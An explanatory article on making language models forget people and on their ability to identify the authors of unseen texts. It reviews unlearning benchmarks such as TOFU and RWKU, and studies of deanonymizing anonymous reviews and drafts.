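# Forgetting Facts About an Author and Removing the Skill of Identifying Authors in Language Models

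## What is the difference between knowing about an author and recognising an author's writing?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained model forget chosen material, such as one person's private data or a copyrighted book. Authorship attribution, a much older field, is the study of how to identify who wrote a text. Both apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can answer questions about an author's life and books, and they can sometimes identify who wrote an unsigned page. Someone who asks a company to make its model forget them may well expect the model to lose both abilities. Whether it does depends on what the model has stored and what it works out each time it reads a text.

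### Weights and prompts

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the predictions are good. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, which hold what the model has kept from its training text and do not change while people use it. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that a model in use applies what it learned earlier, though information in its prompt can still guide the answer. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls what the weights hold parametric memory, and uses activation memory for the temporary values that the network computes from the text it is processing. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual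 Knowledge* that when the two conflict, models often do not use the supplied text.

A model may be able to describe a novelist because its training data included information about her, or because a user has pasted an encyclopedia article about her into the prompt. Changing the model's weights does not remove the information in the article.

### What counts as unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set out a strict definition. Let D be the training data. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence has to go, and the retain set R is everything else, D ∖ F. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models, and Train(D ∖ F) stands for the whole spread of models that training without F could produce. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on D, together with F, and returns an updated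 model Θ′. The unlearning is exact when

Θ′ has the same distribution as Train(D ∖ F).

Under the retraining standard, an unlearned model should behave like one that never saw the forget set. Large models can rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers choose a measure of distance between the two models' distributions and require only that the distance be at most some tolerance τ. The distance may be between the models' weights or their behaviour on a set of prompts, but the comparison is always with a model that never saw the forget set.

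Retraining today's models is often too expensive. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can locate one training example inside a model's weights and delete it, as they could with a database record. They also warn that even if a developer retrained a model without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, it might still draw something that looks like him, because models generalise beyond their examples. Yoon and colleagues add that a "forgotten" answer can survive because the same information may appear elsewhere in the retain set. Under the retraining standard, the model should then keep answering.

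The standard also needs a forget set that someone can write down. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a request to "forget Stephen King" could cover the facts of his life, his works, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. One could add the ability to recognise an unsigned page as his. Entity-level unlearning means making a model forget everything it knows about one person or thing, but this definition leaves unclear which of these "everything" includes.

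Removal takes something out of the model's weights, while suppression leaves it there and stops the model from showing it. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intended. Gradient ascent, the central attempt at removal, reverses the usual training objective on the text to be forgotten (the forget set), so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. Training a model to reply "I don't know" is suppression, and so is filtering its output. However, the survey describes recent findings that many methods meant for removal may in practice work like suppression. A tester can check for this with a relearning attack, which involves training the unlearned model briefly on further text to see whether the lost material comes back.

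### Stylometry and the Federalist Papers

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style. The Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski set out its basics in 1890 to date Plato's dialogues. Its best-known success is the attribution of twelve of the Federalist Papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win New York over to the US Constitution. Later lists of authors disagreed on whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the twelve. Sentence length didn't help, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted small words instead. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve papers to Madison, and most scholars agree, though Rudman (2012) argues that many or all of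 them were joint work.

### One novelist, four tasks

Suppose a novelist called Ottoline Kesby comes from Grimsby and has published four crime novels set in fishing ports. She writes "whilst" where most people now write "while", almost never uses "however", and lets dialogue run for half a page without saying who is speaking. A model was trained on all four novels, with her name on them, along with reviews and interviews.

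If a user asks the model where Kesby grew up, the model can answer from its weights without seeing any of her prose. Tests of forgetting mostly use biographical questions like this one. The best-known benchmark, TOFU, consists of such questions about invented authors.

A second user pastes in a short story that Kesby published unsigned last week and asks who wrote it. The user supplies no list of candidates or writing samples, and the model has no web search, so the task is naming from memory. The story is too new for the model to have memorised it, so the model must use features of the text to arrive at a name stored in its weights. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) set this task with real writers in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Caspar Kaiser as the reviewer of a paper for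 *Nature Sustainability*. It cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's reading of the Easterlin paradox (a puzzle about economic growth and happiness), and British spelling with faintly non-native syntax. Only the last clue is about style. The others help because the model has also stored information about who works on what. A model's explanation need not match the computation behind its answer, but the example still shows that naming from memory can draw on facts about a person as well as their prose style.

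Now a third user pastes in the same unsigned story, together with a few labelled chapters by Kesby and by each of four other crime writers, and asks which of the five wrote it. This is matching: choosing an author by comparing a text with labelled samples, whether those sit in the prompt or in a database. The Federalist study was a case of it. In the simpler of their two analyses, Mosteller and Wallace took 23 papers by Hamilton and 25 by Madison and computed for each paper a weighted sum of word rates,

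y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where xᵢ is how often word i occurs and wᵢ is a weight, chosen so that y tends to come out high for Hamilton and low for Madison. They then tried the sum on 25 other papers by Hamilton and 23 by Madison, to see how it did on material that had played no part in choosing the weights, and only after that turned to the disputed essays. The procedure would run just as well if the two men were called A and B.

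Without writing samples, a model matches texts to authors poorly unless it already has something stored about the candidates. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) reports a test in which three open models received an unsigned text and a list of author labels, with no writing samples. The labels were anonymous identifiers that carried no information about style. The best model was right on 43.3% of texts with three candidates, where random guessing would score 33.3%, and on 8.0% with fifteen, where guessing would score 6.7%.

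The fourth task, verification, doesn't involve names. A user pastes in two unsigned stories and asks whether the same person wrote both. If Kesby wrote both, a model could detect this without ever having heard of her. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, treat attribution and verification as separate tasks and attempt both without explicit supervision, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Their verification results beat those of unsupervised methods that simply prompt a model of similar size. This suggests that models learn much of what verification needs from ordinary training on large amounts of text.

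### The parts of attribution

The examples point to three parts that a model can combine in different ways.

The first is reading features from a text. For style, the useful features are often the ones a writer pays least attention to. Mosteller and Wallace favoured words like "by" and "to" and avoided words like "war", whose frequency depends on the subject. In *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, Iakovlev and Littvay (2026) tested whether style can outweigh subject by comparing how often each three-character sequence occurs in reports by analysts at the US Congressional Research Service. On average, a report was more similar to its own author's work on other topics (0.83, where 1 means identical proportions) than to other analysts' work on the same topic (0.72). Content is also a feature, as the Kaiser review shows.

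The model then compares texts by deciding whether their features are similar enough to suggest one writer. Reading and comparing texts make up most of the attribution skill, which is a general ability, not tied to any particular author, to tell from style and content who wrote a text or which texts share an author.

The remaining part is a style-name link, an association stored in the model's weights between an author's writing style and their name. A model needs a separate link for each author it can identify by style, and it can form one only if that author's writing appeared in its training data under a name or username.

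| Task | Read features from a text | Compare texts | Stored style-name link | Stored facts about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a biographical question | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Naming from memory | Needed | Not needed | Needed, unless content gives the author away | Can help |
| Matching | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Verification | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

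The matching task doesn't require prior knowledge of an author, but a model might still use it. If one of the five crime writers were Agatha Christie, the model might recognise her at once and make little use of the samples.

This analysis covers only the tasks, and a real model could still store everything about an author inseparably. An experiment by Desai and colleagues on 565 Reddit accounts provides some evidence against that. They asked another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, how familiar it was with each account, giving only the username, and separately had it name the writers of real comments. The model reported familiarity and identified the writing for 166 accounts, and did neither for 149. The two results differed for the other 250 accounts (44%). The model reported familiarity with 219 of these but did not identify their writing, and it identified the writing of the other 31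 without reporting familiarity.

Familiarity and recognition clearly go together, but a model can be familiar with a name without recognising the person's writing. The same researchers asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each account, again giving it the username but this time adding the name of the forum. They then had the model guess whose style each comment imitated. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the familiar accounts whose real comments it had identified, compared with 4% of the familiar accounts it had failed to identify. This is roughly what we would expect if linking a name to a style takes more than having heard of the person, and if a model can use that link both to imitate the style and to identify the writer.

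The evidence is limited because a familiarity rating is the model's own report and doesn't test whether it knows biographical facts. A failure to identify someone may also mean only that the comments were short or bland. Only 31 accounts are in the opposite corner, and some may be there because of a bad rating.

### What the definitions leave open

The retraining standard alone determines part of what a model should forget about Kesby. Suppose the forget set contains the interviews, reviews and reference articles about her, but not her novels. A model retrained without that material would still have been trained on four novels under her name, so a perfectly unlearned model should still recognise her prose, even if it could report little about Grimsby. If the forget set also includes the novels, the retrained model would have little basis for linking her name to her prose. It could presumably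 still match her unsigned story to her labelled chapters, since it would have learned how to compare texts from other people's writing.

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model gained from training data and that reaches beyond the examples in that data. In their example, a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right to use, and the model gets better at problems it has never seen. If a model retrained without that data would lack the improvement, a properly unlearned model has to lose it too, not just refuse to repeat the original solutions. Recognising a new Kesby story is a derived capability that a model gains from training on Kesby's novels.

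The attribution skill is harder to trace to particular training data. It probably derives from a very large share of the text, so no manageable forget set corresponds to it. Bogen and colleagues make the general point that removal applies to discrete pieces of training data and cannot target patterns that a model has learned across many of them. Removing the skill would therefore not be unlearning in the strict sense, but it may still be possible.

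Nobody appears to have published an experiment that makes a model unlearn an author and then tests attribution, so much of the evidence has to come from related tasks. That evidence bears on whether making a model forget a person stops it from recognising that person's writing, and whether the skill of identifying authors can itself be removed.

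## What do benchmarks built on fictitious authors measure?

Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Some cover what the model should have forgotten, and the rest cover what it should still know. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found this design in 82% of them. Nearly a third (31%) used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, or WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The evidence for claims that a method can make a model forget a person is often a TOFU score.

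### How TOFU works

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each. The researchers specified details such as each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, and supplied words from real book titles for GPT-4 to use in new ones. An earlier trial of 50 authors without these details was too uniform, with most authors born between 1970 and 1980 and many titles containing "echoes", "shadows", "tides" or "whispers". In the final version, one typical question is about the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents (a florist and a game developer), and another is about the genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in (historical fiction).

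No existing model has learned about these people, so the next step is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The starting score is well above zero because a wrong answer can share many words with the right one.

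The tester then picks a forget set of 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and applies an unlearning method. The method's computation may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, since a method that needs as much computation as retraining would be pointless. The tester also checks for damage to the model's other knowledge, using three sets of questions that are less and less related to the forgotten authors. The first, called the retain set, covers the remaining invented authors, the second covers real authors, and the third covers general facts.

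Maini and colleagues had in mind a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget that article. This would be hard to test with a real person because nobody can easily list every mention of someone in trillions of words of web text, so nobody knows what a model that had never seen those mentions would say. With an invented author, the fine-tuning data is the only possible source of facts about them. The tester can also fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the retain set alone. This copy, which Maini and colleagues call the retain model, provides a version of the retraining standard that takes little compute.

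### The truth ratio

A model might stop giving the right answer and still hold it, so TOFU also looks at the probabilities that the model assigns to answers it doesn't give. For each question q, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase ã of the right answer and five wrong answers â in the same form. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact original wording. The truth ratio is

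R = (average over the five wrong answers of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)) ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer and |a| is the number of tokens in answer a. The exponent corrects for length, because a long answer has a tiny probability even when every word in it is likely. For example, a ten-token answer with probability 0.006 has a corrected value of 0.006^(1/10), or about 0.60.

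Take the question about Montenegro's genre, with some made-up numbers. Suppose the fully fine-tuned model gives the paraphrase "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" a corrected value of 0.60, and gives the five wrong genres 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. The wrong answers average 0.10, so R = 0.10 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.17. Other models might look like this:

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answers (average) | Truth ratio |
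|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on every author | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Never trained on Montenegro | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Trained to reply "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Pushed hard away from the right answer | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15 |

The model that replies "I don't know" gives every answer a low probability, but it still favours the right genre by five to one, almost as strongly as the model that forgot nothing. The model in the last row avoids the correct answer too consistently to resemble a model never trained on Montenegro. The goal is to match the second row, and a high ratio alone doesn't achieve that.

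### Forget quality and model utility

One question can't settle whether two models match, so TOFU compares the truth ratios over the whole forget set. Let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the retain model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, takes the largest gap between the two curves:

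D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.

It turns this gap into a p-value, roughly the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls the p-value "forget quality". A value near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference, and a value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means that the two models are distinguishable. When Maini and colleagues compared a retain model with one trained on all 200 authors, using the questions about the 20 authors to be forgotten, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

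The number of questions matters a great deal here. With n questions for each model, the formula in the paper's appendix works out to

p = 2 exp(−nD²).

Suppose D is 0.15. With two forgotten authors, and so 40 questions, the p-value is about 0.81, which looks like excellent forgetting. With twenty authors and 400 questions, the same D gives a p-value of about 0.0002, a clear failure. A high forget quality on the smallest set is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, and scores on forget sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

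A broken model can also score well on forget quality. If it produces gibberish, it may give right and wrong answers the same tiny probabilities, and its truth ratios can then resemble those of the retain model. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and pair forget quality with a second score, "model utility". This is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which are the probability, ROUGE and truth ratio on each of the three sets that the model should still know, with the truth ratio flipped so that higher is better. The harmonic mean is 9 divided by the sum of the nine reciprocals, so one very low score lowers it sharply. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72, but the harmonic mean is 9 ÷ (8/0.8 + 1/0.05) = 0.30.

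### The first results

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods in 2024. L(F) is the model's average error on the forget set, and L(R) is its error on the retain set. Ordinary training lowers error.

- Gradient ascent raises L(F) and pays no attention to anything else.
- Gradient difference minimises −L(F) + L(R), so it raises the error on the forgotten authors while it trains the model on the others.
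- KL minimisation also raises L(F), but it holds the model's predictions about the retained authors close to what they were before.
- Preference optimisation trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with one of 100 versions of "I don't know", and continues ordinary training on the rest.

All four failed. When the forget set was two authors, the Llama models stayed usable, but forget quality never rose above 0.01, so the test still easily distinguished them from a retain model. With larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality, but by then they were useless for anything else. Some started to produce gibberish after two passes over the forget set. When asked what was next for the invented author Raven Marais, one model began a sentence about a book series and ended it with "running running running".

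When gradient difference removed ten invented authors from Llama, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general knowledge. Facts about similar people seem to rely on some of the same parts of the model, so it is hard to remove one author without affecting what the model knows about similar ones.

### Better scores, and different yardsticks

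Later methods do much better. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials each. It scored each method on forgetting, privacy and utility, and combined the three scores with a harmonic mean. The privacy score comes from attacks that try to work out whether a given example was in the training data.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
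|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model (never saw the forget set) | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, relative to the original model. According to Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, this slows the collapse that gradient ascent causes. SimNPO, a variant, doesn't need the original model for comparison. RMU pushes the model's internal response to the material to be forgotten towards a fixed random direction. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after making the words to be forgotten less likely.

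The retain model's forgetting score is only 0.31, because even a model never trained on these authors can predict part of the answers. A method that scores higher has overshot. Gradient difference reached 0.97 and came last overall, because it behaved so differently from the retain model on the forgotten authors. SimNPO almost exactly matched the retain model's score and kept all its utility, although the attacks used for its privacy score could still find traces of the training data. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

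The TOFU results from 2026 are better again, but hard to compare. *EvoMU* (2026) reports nearly complete forgetting of ten authors, with strong performance on everything else. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses its own two combined measures, one of which has a language model judge the fluency, relevance and correctness of the answers. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, measure forgetting with ROUGE. None of these results is directly comparable with the p-values of 2024.

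A language model builds an internal representation of the text so far and uses it to predict the next token. PINT, a method from Shkabrii and colleagues, changes the model's weights until these representations carry as little information as possible about the next token on the forget set, while keeping them close to the originals on the retain set. After PINT was applied to a forget set of two authors, the model's output described Al-Kuwaiti's father as an actor and his mother as a professor of literature. The output of a model not trained on facts about him was also false (a doctor and a military officer). Both answers are fluent but wrong, a similarity that the retraining standard requires.

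Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with six other methods over about 2,400 settings. They measured the whole trade-off between forgetting and utility for each method, on a scale where 1 means reaching the target with no loss. PINT averaged 0.95 across eight tests, three of which used TOFU, one for each size of its forget set. No other method averaged more than 0.90. They also found that TOFU's utility test includes retain-set answers that NPO and UNDIAL train on, so both methods scored higher on utility than the model did before unlearning.

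The best methods no longer fail as they did in 2024. At least on small models, a developer can now get answers quite close to the retain model's without severely damaging the model's other knowledge and abilities. But the TOFU runs of Shkabrii and colleagues used a model with only one billion weights, and the method succeeded on the same questions it was trained on.

### From listed questions to a whole person

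Someone who asks to be forgotten doesn't supply a complete list of what the model knows about them. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested unlearning without such a list. They gave a model fine-tuned on TOFU only an author's name. The model wrote questions about the author, answered them, and checked its answers several times, and the researchers kept 20 question-answer pairs on which it was consistent. They then ran five unlearning methods on these pairs and tested the resulting models on the author's 20 original TOFU questions. For comparison, they also ran the methods on the original questions.

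Forget quality was lower with the home-made pairs for all five methods. The largest drop, from 0.53 to 0.09, was for a version of NPO that also trains on retained facts. These scores are p-values from a small number of questions, so the answer probabilities are easier to interpret. Before unlearning, the model gave the original answers an average length-corrected probability of 0.99. Unlearning with NPO lowered this to 0.03 when it used the original questions, but only to 0.51 when it used the home-made ones. Much of what the model had learned about the original answers therefore remained when NPO wasn't trained on them directly.

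Preference optimisation failed in another way, by teaching the model to refuse. The model's replies had almost no words in common with the right answers (a ROUGE score of 0.01), but it could still pick the right answer out of a list about half the time, compared with 66% before. Ma and colleagues conclude that the method makes refusals more likely without truly removing the information about the author.

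Forget quality rose for most methods when the researchers improved coverage by replacing some of the pairs they had generated with original ones. Generating more pairs also helped, but it damaged the rest of the model under every method except preference optimisation. Authors that a model learned about in fine-tuning were easier to remove than people it had learned about in its original training. Models learn about all of TOFU's authors in fine-tuning, so its scores probably overstate how well the methods work.

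Two benchmarks use real people instead. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim et al., 2024) introduced ELUDe, which covers 20 people with very popular Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o turned those pages into 15,651 question-answer pairs for the model to forget. Another 90,954 pairs cover 144 "neighbours", people whom the model should still know and whose pages share links in both directions with a target's page. No retain model exists for a real celebrity, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is impossible. *OPT-OUT* instead uses the name "forget quality" for the harmonic mean of three scores, on a scale to 100.

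On this scale, Llama-3.1-8B started at 45.5 for forgetting and 51.2 for retention. NPO without any retained data raised forgetting to 89.7, but retention fell to zero. Opt-Out, the researchers' own method, adds training on the neighbours and a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. It scored 87.8 for forgetting and 46.6 for retention. When the model was instead told in its prompt to refuse questions about the person, with no change to its weights, it scored 64.8 for forgetting and 51.3 for retention.

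The other benchmark, RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), is larger, with 200 famous people as targets and 13,131 test questions (*RWKU*, 2024). It gives the developer a target's name but no forget set, which is closer to a real request. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes its three levels of difficulty: sentences with a blank to fill, direct questions, and adversarial questions that ask about the same fact in an unexpected way. RWKU also includes neighbouring knowledge that the model should remember.

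Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, say that many methods still make a model forget individual questions rather than the whole person. They cite Ma and colleagues for this claim and didn't test it themselves. They try to write a better forget set from a name alone. They ask the model about the person many times, note which other names and works keep coming up, ask about those in turn, and build questions from the associations they find. On RWKU, NPO with these questions cut the score on the targets from 0.68 to 0.33, but it also cut the score on their neighbours from 0.69 to 0.40. With RWKU's own generated questions as the forget set, the scores fell only to 0.64 on the targets and 0.65 on the neighbours.

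Removing one fact precisely is in tension with making a model forget a person, and poor methods are only part of the reason. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a model on the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them without affecting the subjects. RMU lowered accuracy on the subjects from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. PINT is clearly better for removing one fact, but its precision is little help to someone who wants to be forgotten entirely. A method that can remove an occupation without affecting a degree subject may well leave other things in place too, unless someone included them in the forget set.

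Celebrities may not be the right test either. Maini and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to forget a former president, and they expect most real requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents. ELUDe and RWKU test knowledge that a model picked up in its original training, but they cover people who are unusually hard to remove. TOFU controls how often the model has seen each person, but it has to add the knowledge artificially. A private individual with a handful of web pages falls somewhere between the celebrities and TOFU's fictitious authors.

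### Criticism of the benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues criticise the split between questions to forget and questions to retain, because real questions don't come sorted that way. The researchers joined pairs of TOFU questions together. One prompt asked for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, in the forget set) and of another born in Accra in 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, in the retain set). A model not trained on facts about Abilov gave a useless answer to the first part and got the second right. The preference-optimised model refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect whether a prompt concerns forgotten material, let the whole prompt through, and the model named both authors.

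Over many such pairs, models using preference optimisation or ECO mostly refused everything and scored much lower on the retained authors. Gradient ascent, which looks weak on the standard test, was much steadier. This suggests that some high scores come from learning to sort prompts into two groups rather than from forgetting one person.

Thaker and colleagues got their most striking result with a filter that uses no machine learning. Every TOFU pair is meant to contain the author's full name in the question or the answer. The filter searches both the question and answer for the names of forgotten authors and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with an apology. It blocked 100% of the forget questions for the two smaller sets and 99.7% for the largest, where one pair gave only a surname, and it blocked none of the retained questions. The model behind the filter had forgotten nothing. The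 filter doesn't satisfy TOFU's stated goal, since a model that had never been trained on Abilov would not apologise at the mention of his name, and the truth ratio isn't defined for it. Still, anyone who judged by the replies alone would think the unlearning had succeeded.

Thaker and colleagues also criticise RWKU for not specifying exactly what a model should forget. RWKU treats a target and its neighbours as if they shared no facts. But if two singers recorded a duet, the recording is a fact about both, and it isn't clear whether a model that forgets one singer should still know about it. The methods tested in the RWKU paper couldn't do well on targets and neighbours together, and they suspect that doing so may be impossible under RWKU's scoring.

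*K-Bench* (2026) raises another complaint: TOFU tests the model only through direct question answering, so it misses leaks by any other route. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models up to tenfold.

The closest thing to a reply comes from Dorna and colleagues, whose team includes three of TOFU's creators. They test the measures themselves rather than defend the original scores, using 30 models that had learned the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 that hadn't. Some of the first group had learned the facts from biographies or reworded questions, so a good measure had to detect the knowledge regardless of wording. For each measure, they calculated how often it would rank a model with the knowledge above one without it; guessing would score 0.5. The truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95, while ROUGE scored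 0.79, so forgetting reported in ROUGE deserves some caution. The truth ratio was less reliable once the researchers trained the unlearned models further. Overall, they prefer extraction strength, which measures how readily a model completes an answer from its opening words.

That is a good defence of the truth ratio as a detector of stored facts, but it doesn't address the objection about paired questions, which concerns how models behave when a prompt mixes two people. Ren and colleagues take the milder view in their survey that no benchmark is inherently better than the others and that researchers should use several.

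### Authors without writings

TOFU gives its fictitious authors parents, birthplaces, genres and lists of titles, but no text from their books. None of these criticisms covers that gap, which matters most for authorship. The only prose in the dataset is the questions and answers, all written by GPT-4. If Ottoline Kesby were a TOFU author, the model would learn that she comes from Grimsby and sets her crime novels in fishing ports, but it would never be trained on a paragraph that contains "whilst" and is attributed to her. It could not form a style-name link, and a tester would have no unsigned chapter to show it.

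Some of the questions, such as the one about Astana, ask for an author's name, which can make the benchmarks look closer to attribution than they are. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives another example from RWKU, in which a user says how moving *The Green Mile* is and asks who wrote the novel it is based on (Stephen King). Both questions give a fact and ask for the name that goes with it. Whether a model answers them correctly doesn't establish whether it could recognise a page of King's prose.

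A benchmark that uses real writing doesn't necessarily measure whether a model can identify authors. MUSE, a test of forgetting books and news articles, uses the Harry Potter novels as a forget set, so the model has certainly been trained on the author's prose. MUSE checks whether the model can still recite passages and answer questions about the plot, and whether an attacker can tell that the books were in the training data. It doesn't test whether the model can recognize the same author in an unfamiliar passage.

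Maini and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They distinguish entity-level forgetting, the aim of TOFU, from instance-level forgetting, which removes only the answer to a particular question, and behaviour-level forgetting, which removes a way of acting, such as giving harmful replies. They leave behaviour-level forgetting to research on alignment, the effort to make models act in line with human values. Entity-level forgetting should include the link between an author's style and name, but TOFU's 20 questions per author can't show whether that link is gone. The attribution skill is closer to the behaviours that TOFU leaves out, and even a perfect TOFU score wouldn't show whether a model still had it.

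## How well can current models name the author of a text they have never seen?

TOFU's invented authors have no writing to recognise, so testing whether a model can name an author from memory requires real people. It also requires texts that the model can't have read in training, because otherwise the model might give the right name by remembering the passage and its byline. Unpublished drafts qualify, as does anything that appeared after the model's release.

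When given a text it has never seen, the best model of late 2026 names the right person about a third to just over half of the time, depending on the kind of text. It does far better with people who have published a lot and rarely names those who have published little.

### Writers who tested themselves

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave some of her unpublished drafts to Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who wrote them. She describes the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. The model named her from 125 words of a column about the television series *Servant of the People*. It also named her from a pupil's progress report, a film review (a genre she had never published in) and a 15-year-old college application essay. It needed more text, about 500 words, to name her from a fantasy novel.

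Other models did worse on the same passages. ChatGPT named the right author for the film review and the essay, but wrongly attributed the column to Matt Yglesias and the novel to K.J. Parker. Gemini wrongly attributed the column to Scott Alexander. A week earlier, the previous version of Claude had named the wrong author for the film review.

Piper used the app's private mode with memory off. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and so did Piper when she used Anthropic's API instead of the app. Still, these are one person's trials on passages she picked herself, and she doesn't say how many she tried. She has also published far more than most people.

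The blogger Jeff Kaufman repeated the exercise in *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026). He used a paragraph from an unpublished post about a family member giving up dairy, a 55-word passage about a family gathering, and an email to the board of a dance group about which way its fans should blow. Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini each named him from all three. But every model failed on four drafts of his college application essays from 2003, although the shortest was 332 words. Kaufman suspects that his style has changed more than Piper's.

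Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that when its writer Tom Chivers gave a model a segment of his 2019 book, the model also named him as the author. This is weaker evidence, since the model may well have been trained on that segment with his name on it.

### A test on 18,677 texts

The main evidence comes from Desai and colleagues, who tested models on six collections of texts. By far the largest contains 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities ever became public. Only Hal Daumé III, a team member who had co-chaired the conference's programme, had access to these reviews, with approval from his university's ethics board. Four members of the team and two doctoral students contributed another 398 of their own reviews.

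The other four collections are public: journal peer reviews, papers on language technology, short stories and novel excerpts, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. All of these texts appeared after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so they can't have been in its training data. This is slightly less certain for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out after the researchers had finished collecting the texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but such dates usually cover only the main phase of training, so later phases could have included some of the texts.

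The researchers removed bylines, email addresses and links from the texts, but left in some indirect clues, such as a writer's citations of their own work. Each model received one text at a time and had to name the author from memory. For papers, naming any of the authors counted as correct, and for Reddit the model had to give the exact username. The table shows the percentage of texts each model got right.

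| Collection | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55 | 49 | 38 | 22 | 5 |
| Team's own reviews | 396 | 56 | 41 | 41 | 9 | 3 |
| Journal reviews | 789 | 39 | 28 | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Papers | 90 | 57 | 43 | 40 | 29 | 10 |
| Stories | 191 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 25 | 3 |
| Reddit comments | 1,230 | 32 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

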